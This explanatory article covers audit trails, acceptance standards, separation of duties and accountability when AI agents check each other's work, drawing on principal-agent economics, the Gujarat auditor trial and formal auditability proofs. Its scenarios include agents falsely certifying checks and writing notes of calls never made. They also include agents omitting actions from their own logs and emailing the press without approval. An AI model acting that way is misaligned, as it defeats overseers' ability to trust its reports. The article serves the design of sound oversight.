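# Assurance and sign-off in organisations of AI agents: audit trails, acceptance standards, approval rights and accountability

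## What sign-off has to achieve when agents do the work

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, carry it out with tools and look at the result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI Organizations" for systems of several agents that take on different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. In these organisations, agents often check each other's work. In the software team built for the paper, a project-manager agent splits a specification into tickets, coding agents work through the tickets, and each coder asks another for approval, which the other can refuse with comments.

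Such arrangements are new. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe coding tools that start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel, and customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to another. They had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect agents across several business functions.

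The principal is the person or body that wants the work done and whose requirements count. The operator deploys and runs the agents. One company often fills both roles, but when a firm hands its accounts to an outside provider, the firm is the principal and the provider is the operator. The task and the authority to do it pass from the principal to one agent and then to the next, along a delegation chain. At the end of the chain a person or system signs off, and the principal acts on that sign-off, usually without redoing the work.

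### A payment to a supplier

Criminals write to companies whose agents pay suppliers, pose as a supplier and give a new bank account for the next payment. The usual defence is to check the request through a different channel. A 2024 FBI public notice recommended secondary channels or two-factor authentication for verifying changes in account information, and an older FBI page, *business email compromise*, advised confirming any change of account number with the person making the request. MOREnet's *Verify Before Trust*, guidance for finance staff, recommends calling a number already known to be valid, having a second person review the payment or account update, and documenting every check. The known number matters because a number in the fraudulent email reaches the fraudster.

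The company forbids payments to a changed bank account until a person has confirmed the change by phone. Whoever set up the agents turned this rule into a software check that the field "bank change approved" is true.

The agent that handles supplier records receives an email giving a supplier's new bank account. It finds nothing odd, enters the new number and sets the verification field to true. A checking agent confirms that the field is true for every changed account in the payment run. A compliance agent then certifies that the payment met the written standard for bank changes, and the company's treasurer sees the certificate and releases the run. The certificate is accurate, but nobody phoned to check the new account, and the money goes to whoever wrote the email.

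| Part of the arrangement | What it is | In the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the principal needs to be true of the work, whether or not anyone has written it down | A person has confirmed the new account by phone |
| Acceptance standard | The written tests or criteria that work must pass before acceptance | The field "bank change approved" is true |
| Evidence | Whatever bears on whether the work passes | The value of the field; a call record, had there been a call |
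| Approval right | The authority to let an action or a piece of work go ahead, or to stop it | The treasurer's power to release or hold the run |
| Certificate | A statement, on which others rely, that work or conduct met a named standard | The compliance agent's statement about the payment |
| Reliance | What someone does, or leaves undone, because of the certificate | The treasurer releases the money without asking about a call |

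Behind all of these lies the audit trail: the records from which a later reader can reconstruct who did what, and on whose authority.

### Where the certificate and the requirement part

The requirement may never be written down. Perhaps the finance director has always phoned suppliers and everyone in the office knows it, but the agents' instructions require only that invoices go out on time. A checker that compares the work with the written standard cannot detect a rule missing from it. Writing the rule down helps but is rarely enough. "Confirmed by phone" doesn't specify which number to call or whether anyone who answers at the supplier will do. Reid and colleagues list a related problem, the specification-execution gap, in which an instruction exists but the agent interprets it at runtime differently from how the principal meant it.

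In the supplier case as told, the company had a rule, and most of the trouble lies in the criterion used in its place. The company would find the field marked true if somebody had called, but also if an agent had thought the email looked convincing. Computer-security researchers met this gap between data and fact in ordinary bookkeeping long before there were agents. David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, reprinted in a workshop volume by the US standards agency NIST, argues that in most commercial systems the integrity of information matters more than its confidentiality. *Commercial Security*, a Cambridge University teaching page on their work, points out that a stock list or ledger can be checked against something physical, since someone can go and count the stock. A phone call leaves nothing to check afterwards unless some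 system recorded it at the time, so the company must decide what will count as proof of a call before the agents start work.

Suppose it does, and now requires a note of each call. The evidence is then the weak point, because an agent can write a note about a call it never made. If the agent's own record shows that it made no call, the note is an overclaim, a report of work that the record contradicts. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats self-reporting by working agents as useful but insufficient, because the agent under evaluation may also be the component that has to report the action. Cryptography does not solve this problem, because a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) can help show that nobody altered the note after a certain time, but not that the note is true. (There are formal results on what records can and cannot prove.) The telephone carrier's log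 would be better evidence because it is an independent record, meaning one written by a system that neither the audited agent nor its operating team controls.

Evidence can also simply be missing, and missing records are hard to see. Brömme proposes a ratio for this,

C = M / N_expected,

where N_expected is the number of events that ought to have left a record and M is the number of those for which a validated record exists. Say the supplier database shows 40 changed accounts in a month and the carrier's log has matching calls for 37 of them. Then C is 37/40, or 0.925, and three changes need explaining. The figure of 40 has to come from somewhere other than the call records. Someone who works out the expected number of calls by going through the call notes will get 37 out of 37, because the missing calls have dropped out of the denominator too. Brömme is careful to say that even C = 1 is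 no proof of completeness, since the list of expected events may itself have gaps.

An approver may also sign off without looking. The treasurer has forty green ticks on a screen and a button to approve them. Reid and colleagues name over-trust in automated outputs and fatigue from repeated requests among the reasons such reviews become a formality, and experiments have tried to measure the effect. According to Brömme, a recorded approval supports the claim that someone recorded a particular decision, but it does not establish that the approver understood the consequences. Attention alone would not have caught the problem with this payment, because a treasurer who opened the supplier's entry and read the field carefully would still have seen the word "true". The approver needs evidence that the earlier checks did not use, such as the carrier's log, and enough time to examine it and refuse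 if necessary.

The remaining gap is between what a certificate states and what its reader takes it to mean. The compliance agent certified that the payment met the written standard, but the treasurer took this to mean that someone had phoned. Brömme describes an audit agent's output as a signed claim about selected records, "not compliance itself", and proposes writing such claims in six parts: the event, the property asserted, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat considered. For the supplier payment, the claim would read roughly as follows.

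- Event: the change of bank account.
- Property: the field was true when the payment run closed.
- Mechanism: the checking agent looked the field up in the database.
- Assumption: only a person who has made the call can set the field.
- Limitation: the lookup does not establish that a call took place.
- Threat in view: payment of a change that nobody has approved.

The assumption is false, and anyone who had been made to write it out would probably have noticed.

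It matters which of these gaps exists, because fixing one doesn't fix the others. For instance, a tamper-proof log of the field would preserve a value that never meant what the company needed it to mean.

### Separation of duties, and two agents that think alike

Companies have long guarded against bad payments through separation of duties, the rule that whoever does a task may not also approve it. A common form in finance departments is maker-checker, in which one employee, the maker, enters a transaction and another, the checker, reviews and releases it. MOREnet's second staff member is a checker. Under this rule, a dishonest maker needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past someone who may not make the same one.

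This carries over to agents quite easily as a rule about permissions, and software can enforce it more strictly than an office can. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for governing the documents that agents draw on, has a mode in which the author of a document version cannot publish it. Every change of status passes through the interface that makes this check, so a misbehaving client program cannot skip it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) splits the power to act among three layers. Language-model agents propose an action. A deterministic policy engine, which always returns the same result for the same input, decides under policies that the agents cannot edit. A third layer issues the token that lets the action go ahead.

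Independence of judgement is harder to copy. Let E be the event that the maker gets a bank change wrong, and M the event that the checker misses the error. The chance that a bad change goes through is

P(E) × P(M | E).

If, to use invented figures, the maker errs on 2% of changes and the checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.2% of changes go through with an error. If the checker shares the maker's blind spots and misses 80% of its errors, the figure rises to 1.6%, which is little better than the 2% with no checker.

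Reid and colleagues point out that agents can share blind spots through a common base model, common training or a common prompt. Using different models does not help if both are instructed to treat a true field as an approval. In the supplier case, a checking agent from a rival laboratory could still have passed the payment. A shared operator is a different problem. If one administrator writes both agents' prompts, holds both sets of credentials and can access the logs, the agents stay separate only as long as the administrator keeps them so. ContextNest's condition is met whenever author and publisher have different identities, but one person could have created both. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) would require any agent that can move assets to have a persistent identifier, a registered purpose, one identity per running instance and controlled custody of its keys,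 along with segregation-of-duties checks. These measures make it harder for one agent to pose as two, but they do not address whether two agents judge alike.

Human checkers also have something to lose. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability, the ordinary deterrents, do not apply to agents.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* acknowledges that the separation in the three-layer design makes collusion difficult only on the assumption that the inputs are sound. If a field were wrongly set to true, a deterministic engine applying the company's criterion would let the payment through every time.

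I would not conclude from this that separation is useless for agents, and neither do the people who study it.

Reid and colleagues count separation of duties among the practices that organisations can extend to agents without reinventing them, and an agent that cannot release its own payments is safer than one that can. For teams too small to have separate departments, Brömme suggests separate keys, outside audit services or observers with read-only access. In the supplier case, the most useful separation would be between the agent that reads the email and whatever sets the field that the checking agent looks up. If only a named employee could set that field, after a call confirmed by the carrier's log, the lookup would give some evidence that the call took place.

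### Cause, accountability and liability

When the real supplier asks where its money is, the company will want to know who caused the loss, who is accountable for it and who must pay, and these can be different parties.

A better choice of criterion months earlier would have stopped the payment just as surely as correcting the agent's step of setting the field to true. People who trace failures in agent systems often look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. Here, that search would find the agent's step but miss the choice of criterion, because it covers only the run, and the person who chose the criterion does not appear in the run's log. Reid and colleagues also allow for cases with no decisive step, where harm results from many actions that were each reasonable.

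Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, and it can fall on someone who never touched the payment, such as the finance director. Reid and colleagues compare this with the way leaders answer for their staff. They want an identifiable responsible party for every agent, and they hold that an AI system cannot itself be answerable because nobody can sanction it. Brömme's model organisation has a "CEO agent" at the top, but binding decisions and legal accountability stay with human officers or the legal entity. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. This is compatible with the other two positions where the receiving party can bear consequences. For example, a company can, by contract, make an outside accounts firm answer to it for payments.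 It is hard to see what it would mean for the agent that read the email to be accountable in this way. Even if the task passes through five agents, accountability remains with the people and firms that started the chain or agreed to run it.

Legal liability is the narrower question of whether a statute, a contract or a court obliges someone to compensate the injured party or pay a penalty. The finance director may have to explain the loss to the board without owing anyone money, and the company may owe money for an error that no employee made. An audit trail can help with all of this, but it cannot make up for a role that nobody assigned beforehand. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability in advance to system owners, approval authorities or control owners, so that it does not depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

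### What different kinds of evidence can show

Much of the evidence on AI agents dates from 2026, and much of it is in preprints. Some of the most useful evidence on checkers is older and concerns people. Economic models show when a checker has reason to report honestly, given assumptions about pay and penalties. A field trial with human auditors can test that reasoning in a working industry, but applying the results to agents remains an inference. Proofs about records hold whenever their assumptions do, so the uncertainty is about whether a real system meets those assumptions.

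Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one feature of a set-up at a time, but their tasks are usually tidier than paid work. Benchmarks score methods for finding an error against answers that someone has already marked, so they don't show how a method would perform on an unmarked failure. Observation of deployed systems covers real work but seldom has a comparison group. A case report can show that a failure happened, and often how, but gives little idea of how common it is. Law and standards settle who owes which duty, but the other kinds of evidence have to show whether a company that meets those duties ends up with certificates it can rely on.

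## Economic theory of checkers, and a field trial with human auditors

A checker who finds a fault in someone else's work has to decide whether to report it. Economists have studied this decision for about forty years, mostly in human supervisors and auditors. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top.

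### A supervisor who can keep quiet

The model has a principal who owns the business, a worker who produces, and a supervisor who watches the worker on the principal's behalf.

1. The worker learns whether the job is easy or hard, then decides how much effort to make. Output depends on both, so a principal who sees only the output can't tell a lazy worker on an easy job from a diligent one on a hard job.
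2. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how easy the job was, and sometimes finds nothing. He can hide proof but cannot forge it.
3. The supervisor and the worker can make a side deal that the principal does not see.
4. The supervisor hands over his proof or reports that he has none, and the principal pays both of them according to the output and the report.

The worker wants the principal to see proof that the job was hard, because it excuses a low output. But the worker loses money if the supervisor reports proof that the job was easy, so the worker may offer the supervisor a favour to keep quiet. Tirole proposes contracts that make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the favour. The principal loses nothing by considering only these contracts, since he could write the result of any side deal he foresaw into the contract himself.

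The same reasoning covers proof of a defect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of items are defective and that a supervisor who looks can prove 80% of the defects, or 8 per 100 items. Each reported defect costs the worker 100 in unpaid rework, so the worker would give up to 100 to avoid a report. Favours usually lose value because they have to stay hidden, so suppose one that costs the worker 100 is worth only 60 to the supervisor. A supervisor on a flat salary gains by accepting the favour and hiding the proof. If the company pays 60 for each proven defect, the supervisor no longer gains. These rewards cost the company 8% of 60, or 4.80 per item. If an undetected defect costs the company 500, the reports save it 40 per item, far more than the rewards cost. If an undetected defect costs only 50, the company loses money by paying 60 for each report.

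The company could also halve the charge for rework. The favour would then be worth at most 30 to the supervisor, so a reward of 30 would be enough, but the worker would have less reason to avoid defects.

All this assumes that the supervisor cannot forge proof. If he could, a payment for each proven defect would tempt him to invent defects, or to threaten workers with invented ones. An AI agent can easily write a false note, so for AI agents the assumption is reasonable only where the proof comes from an independent record.

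A supervisor can also take a favour for not looking at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added this possibility and a cost of supervision to the model. In the example, a check costs the worker 8 per item on average, so a favour for skipping it is worth up to 4.80 to the supervisor. If looking costs the supervisor another 3 per item in time and trouble, the reward for a proven defect has to rise from 60 to 97.50 before looking pays as much as taking the favour. If looking costs almost nothing, a reward of 60 is nearly enough. This fits the paper's finding that the principal can ignore such deals when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

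### When part of the job is hard to measure

Checkers usually have other duties that nobody can count, and rewards for proven defects can draw their attention away from those duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks. One example was the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought they would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

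In the mathematical version, the worker chooses a list of efforts t, one for each task. The efforts bring the employer a benefit B(t) and cost the worker C(t). The employer sees only noisy measures of them, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at some rate on each measure. Writing a for the list of bonus rates, the employer and the worker together gain

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r aᵀΣa,

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes how noisy the measures are. The last term is the cost of making someone's pay depend partly on luck. The employer looks for the bonus rates that make the total as large as possible, knowing that the worker will respond with whatever efforts pay best.

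Suppose that C depends only on the worker's total attention, so that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. A bonus on one task then draws attention away from the rest. If an important task has no usable measure, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when another task has a good measure and the worker responds strongly to pay. This requires a worker who will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure.

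In the supplier case, a company can easily count the payment runs a checker clears in a day, but not the times the checker stops to ask whether "approved" meant that somebody had phoned. A bonus for runs cleared would encourage the checker to work faster and ask that question less often.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered remedies other than pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives, and the rest to another with weaker incentives. It can also restrict what a worker may do besides the job. In their account, a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to do private business in working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work.

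They also concluded that each task should be the responsibility of just one person. An organisation can still have two checkers if it gives them different tasks. One can compare a payment with the supplier database while the other looks for the call in the carrier's log. If both check the same field, each can reasonably leave the check to the other.

### An approver who knows less than the proposer

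A treasurer with no reason to hide anything may still approve whatever arrives. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains this by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal can always overrule a subordinate, but without information of her own she risks replacing the proposal with something worse, so she accepts it.

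Let E be the chance that the principal finds out enough to choose for herself, and e the chance that the subordinate does. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows the options, he proposes his own favourite, and this is worth kB to her on average, where k lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither knows anything, nothing goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

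E·B + (1 − E)·e·k·B.

Suppose a treasurer has time to investigate one payment in ten, the human staff know the details of nine in ten, and k is 0.8. The treasurer really decides 10% of the payments and the staff 81%, although the treasurer signs every one. The expected value is 0.1B + 0.81 × 0.8B, or about 0.75B. If the treasurer refused every payment they had not investigated, it would be only 0.1B, so signing on trust makes sense.

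Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards. They give the example of an external member of a thesis jury who waits until the thesis is finished to get involved. By then there is usually no time to form an independent view, so the examiner has to accept the thesis. An approver who first hears of a payment when the payment run is about to close is in much the same position.

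In the model, closer scrutiny gives a subordinate less reason to find things out, because he expects the principal to overrule him more often. If the treasurer investigated half of the payments and the staff responded by learning the details of only half, the expected value would drop to 0.70B, before counting the treasurer's extra time.

The conclusion that trust is worthwhile depends on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that the subordinate's favourite project always leaves the principal with some gain. Fraud violates this assumption, because a payment to a criminal's account is a loss. Approving proposals without examining them then makes sense only if bad ones are rare enough, and how rare they are after a check depends on the checker's error rates.

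### The value of a certificate in numbers

Suppose that a share d of the work is defective, and that a checker passes a defective item with probability m and a sound one with probability s. The share of defective items among those that pass is

dm / (dm + (1 − d)s).

If 10% of items are defective, and a checker passes 20% of defective items and 95% of sound ones, it passes 2 defective and 85.5 sound items in every 100. Of the 87.5 items it certifies, 2.3% are defective, compared with 10% before the check.

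A second checker with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, passes 20% of the 2 defective items and 95% of the 85.5 sound ones, leaving 0.4 defective items among about 81.6, or 0.5%. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes everything the first one passed, and the defective share stays at 2.3%.

| Checkers who must all pass the item | Defective among passed items | Sound work rejected |
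|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| One | 2.3% | 5% |
| Two with identical errors | 2.3% | 5% |
| Two with errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Two with independent errors | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Three with independent errors | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Extra checkers also reject more work that is sound, and somebody then has to review it again or redo it. This is easy to forget when checks cost little to run.

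Agreement between two checkers is poor evidence of their quality. Checkers with identical errors agree on every item, including the defective ones they pass. To find out which row of the table applies, a company needs items whose true condition it has established in some other way. (Experimenters have measured how far the errors of different language models overlap.)

The value of a certificate also depends on the quality of the work that reaches the checker. If 30% of items were defective instead of 10%, 8.3% of the items the same single checker passed would be defective, even though it was no worse at checking. A firm that switches to a cheaper, more error-prone worker agent therefore makes every certificate downstream less reliable, even if it doesn't change the checker.

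Extra checkers do not help with a requirement missing from the standard. If 5% of the bank changes had no phone call, and those changes look like all the others, about 5% of the passed changes will lack a call whether the company uses one checker or ten.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of checkers' incentives in a working industry. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat, India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. As formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in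 a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, and inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements. An auditor could gain more business from a reputation for leniency, and that business corresponds to the favour in Tirole's model.

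The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 233 of them went into a new system and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
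- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The re-measurements showed that audits under the old system had badly understated pollution. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% as in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The re-measurements put 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures that would show compliance without attracting attention.

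Across all the pollutants, re-measurement found 56% of readings at the old-system plants within the limits, while auditors reported a further 29 percentage points as compliant. The new system reduced this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. In the terms used for certificates above, at least 34% of the old system's "compliant" readings were false, and the corresponding minimum under the new system was about 8%. (These are minimums because some errors ran the other way, and they treat the re-measurements as the truth.)

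Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and they reported compliance less often at the plants where the central fund paid them. So the results differed not simply because the new system attracted better auditors, and incompetence was not the main reason for the old system's reports.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 0.5% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.14. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

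Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The harshest were a closure warning and disconnection from the power supply. The regulator imposed one of these in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, and in over 70% when it was at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

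The researchers introduced the parts of the reform as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts need each other. Auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody re-checked their readings, and re-checks alone would give them only a weak incentive to be accurate if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. The researchers also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. There is some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been declining, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonus began. But the timing of the bonus was not random, so something else that changed with the new year could have caused the jump.

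The reformed system still had weaknesses. Each year about 30% of its plants filed no audit, roughly as many as before the trial, and a regulator who looked only at the reports would have missed them. Re-checkers used the same equipment and procedures as auditors, so their readings were comparable, but re-checking would not reveal a fault in the method. Both would also have missed any harmful substance outside the prescribed list. The bonus rewarded accurate readings but not the recommendations for controlling pollution that auditors also had to make, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that auditors may have put less effort into those recommendations.

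The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 and benefits of about $7,300 per plant, but the cost estimate is incomplete.

### Agents without wages

An AI agent draws no salary and has no career to protect, so the bonus that worked on auditors in Gujarat would not motivate the agent that cleared the supplier payment. Reid and colleagues' point that dismissal and liability do not deter agents applies equally to Tirole's reward for honest reporting. A critic of the analogy can add that the supplier case involved no side deal. The economists' models also describe people who know what they want and pursue it consistently, whereas rewording a prompt can change what an agent does. On this view, it would be better to treat bad checks as faults of ability or instruction than as a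 problem of incentives.

The critic is right about wages, but other things, such as training, can bias an agent's conduct. Developers often train models by reinforcing outputs that score well. If the score rose whenever a job finished, a checking model might have learned to favour approving work. The company that deploys the model may have no way of knowing this.

An assigned target can have a similar effect. An operator might tell a checking agent to clear every payment run by Friday without saying how carefully to read each entry. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning about measured and unmeasured tasks then applies fairly directly, with the target in place of the bonus. An agent bears no income risk, so the risk term in their formula drops out, but they note that their analysis does not depend on risk aversion.

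The analogy fits the operator best, because firms certainly respond to money. An outside accounts firm whose fee depends on producing clean certificates may choose the checking model, write the prompt and replace either at will. Plants in Gujarat had to find a lenient auditor, but this firm can make one by editing a few lines of text. It can also keep a strict checker and rerun it until the item passes. If a checker passes a defective item 20% of the time, and its errors vary independently between runs, the chance of at least one pass in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A principal who relies on such certificates should therefore choose the checker, fix the number of runs in advance and keep a record of every run, stored where the operator cannot delete it.

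Aghion and Tirole's account of rubber-stamping applies to AI agents with little change. In their basic model, the subordinate receives a constant wage and does not respond to money, and the approver approves proposals for lack of information. A treasurer with ten minutes to review forty payments is in the same position whether clerks or software proposed them. Aghion and Tirole also find that close supervision makes subordinates less diligent, but that result depends on what the subordinates want and has no obvious counterpart in AI agents. The arithmetic of certificates does not depend on motives. Restrictions on what an agent may do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a substitute for incentives, work through permissions and do not require pay either.

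Random re-checks are useful for agents even if they deter nobody, because they provide the error rates that a certificate's value depends on. If a company re-examines 20% of the 875 items passed by the checker in the earlier example, it should expect to find about four defects among those 175. If it finds fifteen, either the checker or the incoming work has got worse.

Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the principal changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. This is awkward to arrange in a factory but easy in software. A company could insert ten false changes to bank details into each month's run, block the resulting payments, and count how many of the changes its checkers approve.

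Deterrence is more doubtful. The auditors in Gujarat had reason to expect consequences if a re-check went badly. An agent that keeps no memory between runs will not change after a bad re-check unless somebody retrains it, rewrites its prompt or replaces the model, so the penalty has to fall on whoever can do that. A direct test could follow the comparison of audit firms that worked under both systems. Several operators would run the same checking model, some paid by the firms whose work it checks and others paid a flat fee from a central fund. Researchers would then re-examine a random sample of the work each operator had passed.

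## Formal results: what an audit trail can prove

A company can use random re-checks to find out how often its checkers err, but a re-checker must know what a certificate claims and which records could show it to be false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) begins with the wording of such claims. A firm that announces "a person approves every external email" has not specified a rule, a period or a record, so two honest auditors could read the same logs and reach different conclusions.

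### Fixing the claim before reading the records

In Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone gives a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for deciding

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. For the supplier payments, an auditable claim might be that every new bank account the company paid in March met version 2 of its call-back rule. The bank's records would list the accounts, and the phone carrier's log would show the calls. A new account with no call before the first payment would count as a violation.

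Many such claims take the form "every action of this kind met the policy", and an auditor can reach one of three verdicts on them. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. If the violation is an absence, such as an approval that nobody gave, the record that should have held the approval must be complete for the period, because the approval could have been given and its entry lost.

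The method comes from accounting. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Zhao leaves out other auditing practices, including sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter). A claim about "every" email is therefore contradicted by one bad email in ten thousand, just as it would be by five thousand. A principal who can tolerate a few exceptions should say so in the claim.

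The definition extends Auditable Agents, an earlier framework by some of the same researchers, which is about whether a single action complied with a stated policy. A claim about all actions is harder to check, because the auditor also has to know that none were left out.

Claims based on test scores need similar care. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, the research group's own benchmark of methods for spotting agents with more permissions than their task needs. It covers 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of five rules scored 0.654 overall on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 on which both misses and false alarms lower the score. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the rules on two sources. On another source, a method that read only the order of the declarations got a perfect score, so a high score there reflects how the data was assembled. A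 buyer quoted an overall score should ask for the score on each source and the score of a trivial method, such as flagging everything.

### An email to the press

Zhao invented the following case and its records for teaching. A firm's document agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. Under policy P-7, version 3, every external email with an attachment must be covered by a grant that a signed-in person approved beforehand. A grant is a permission that an authorization server issues and records. It must name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. The claim is that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 met this policy. This is narrower than "a person approves every external email", because it excludes emails without attachments and lets one approval cover several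 documents for the same recipient.

Three systems keep the relevant records. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway.

In the first case, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. From it, the auditor can see that the agent can email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and that someone set up an approval step. The auditor can neither prove nor disprove the claim about March, because a configuration contains no emails.

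With all three logs, the auditor can check an email of 4 March. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment. Four seconds later the gateway recorded a delivery to that recipient, and the hash it computed from the attachment matched. This email met the policy, but to support the claim the auditor would need a similar match for every other delivery in March.

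On 6 March the agent sent an email with an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's name from the agent's chat window, but no grant. The authorization server's log is complete for the period and has no grant that covers the email either. The missing grant contradicts the claim for the whole month, whatever the other records contain. Alvarez may still have wanted the email sent.

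For another email, the agent's log again contains no grant, but a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. A grant may have existed, so the auditor cannot report a violation.

In the last variation, the agent's log has valid signatures and passes every cryptographic check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the email stays undecidable until a record shows who sent it. Zhao suggests that the gateway should record which client program sent each message.

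The press email and the one from the lost hour differ because the authorization server's log covers only the first. An operator with something to hide would therefore be better off losing that log than handing it over. Zhao would report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence. A principal can settle this beforehand by contract, for instance by treating every undecidable payment as a failed one. The regulator in Gujarat had much the same problem with plants that filed no audit.

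### Two histories with the same records

An auditor checks a claim against a set of records R, and usually more than one history of events could have produced R. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The rule depends only on R, so it must give the same verdict for every history that fits R. If the claim is true in one of these histories and false in another, a sound rule must return "undecidable".

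For example, an agent's log lists emails a and b, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent c without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor with only this log cannot tell which happened, but the gateway's log would include c only if the agent sent it.

Zhao's proofs apply this argument under a few assumptions. The agent and the team that runs it count as one audited party. This party may omit actions from its records but never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account holder gave that approval.

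Three conditions follow for any claim that an auditor wants to support.

1. Coverage. There must be evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as an independent record of each action. Without it, take any history in which the claim is true and add a violation that the agent leaves out of its log. If no independent record changes, the claim is now false on the same evidence.
2. Authorization. If the policy requires a person to approve each action with its details, such as the recipient, independent records must show that approval and those details. Otherwise, take a history in which the person approved and remove the approval. The agent's log can still contain it, because the assumption against invented entries covers actions but not approvals.
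3. Completeness as well as integrity. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the agent's own entries cannot make up for missing coverage, because an omitted action changes none of them.

Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than proving it. One action in scope and a complete grant log that contains no grant for that action are enough, as with the press email.

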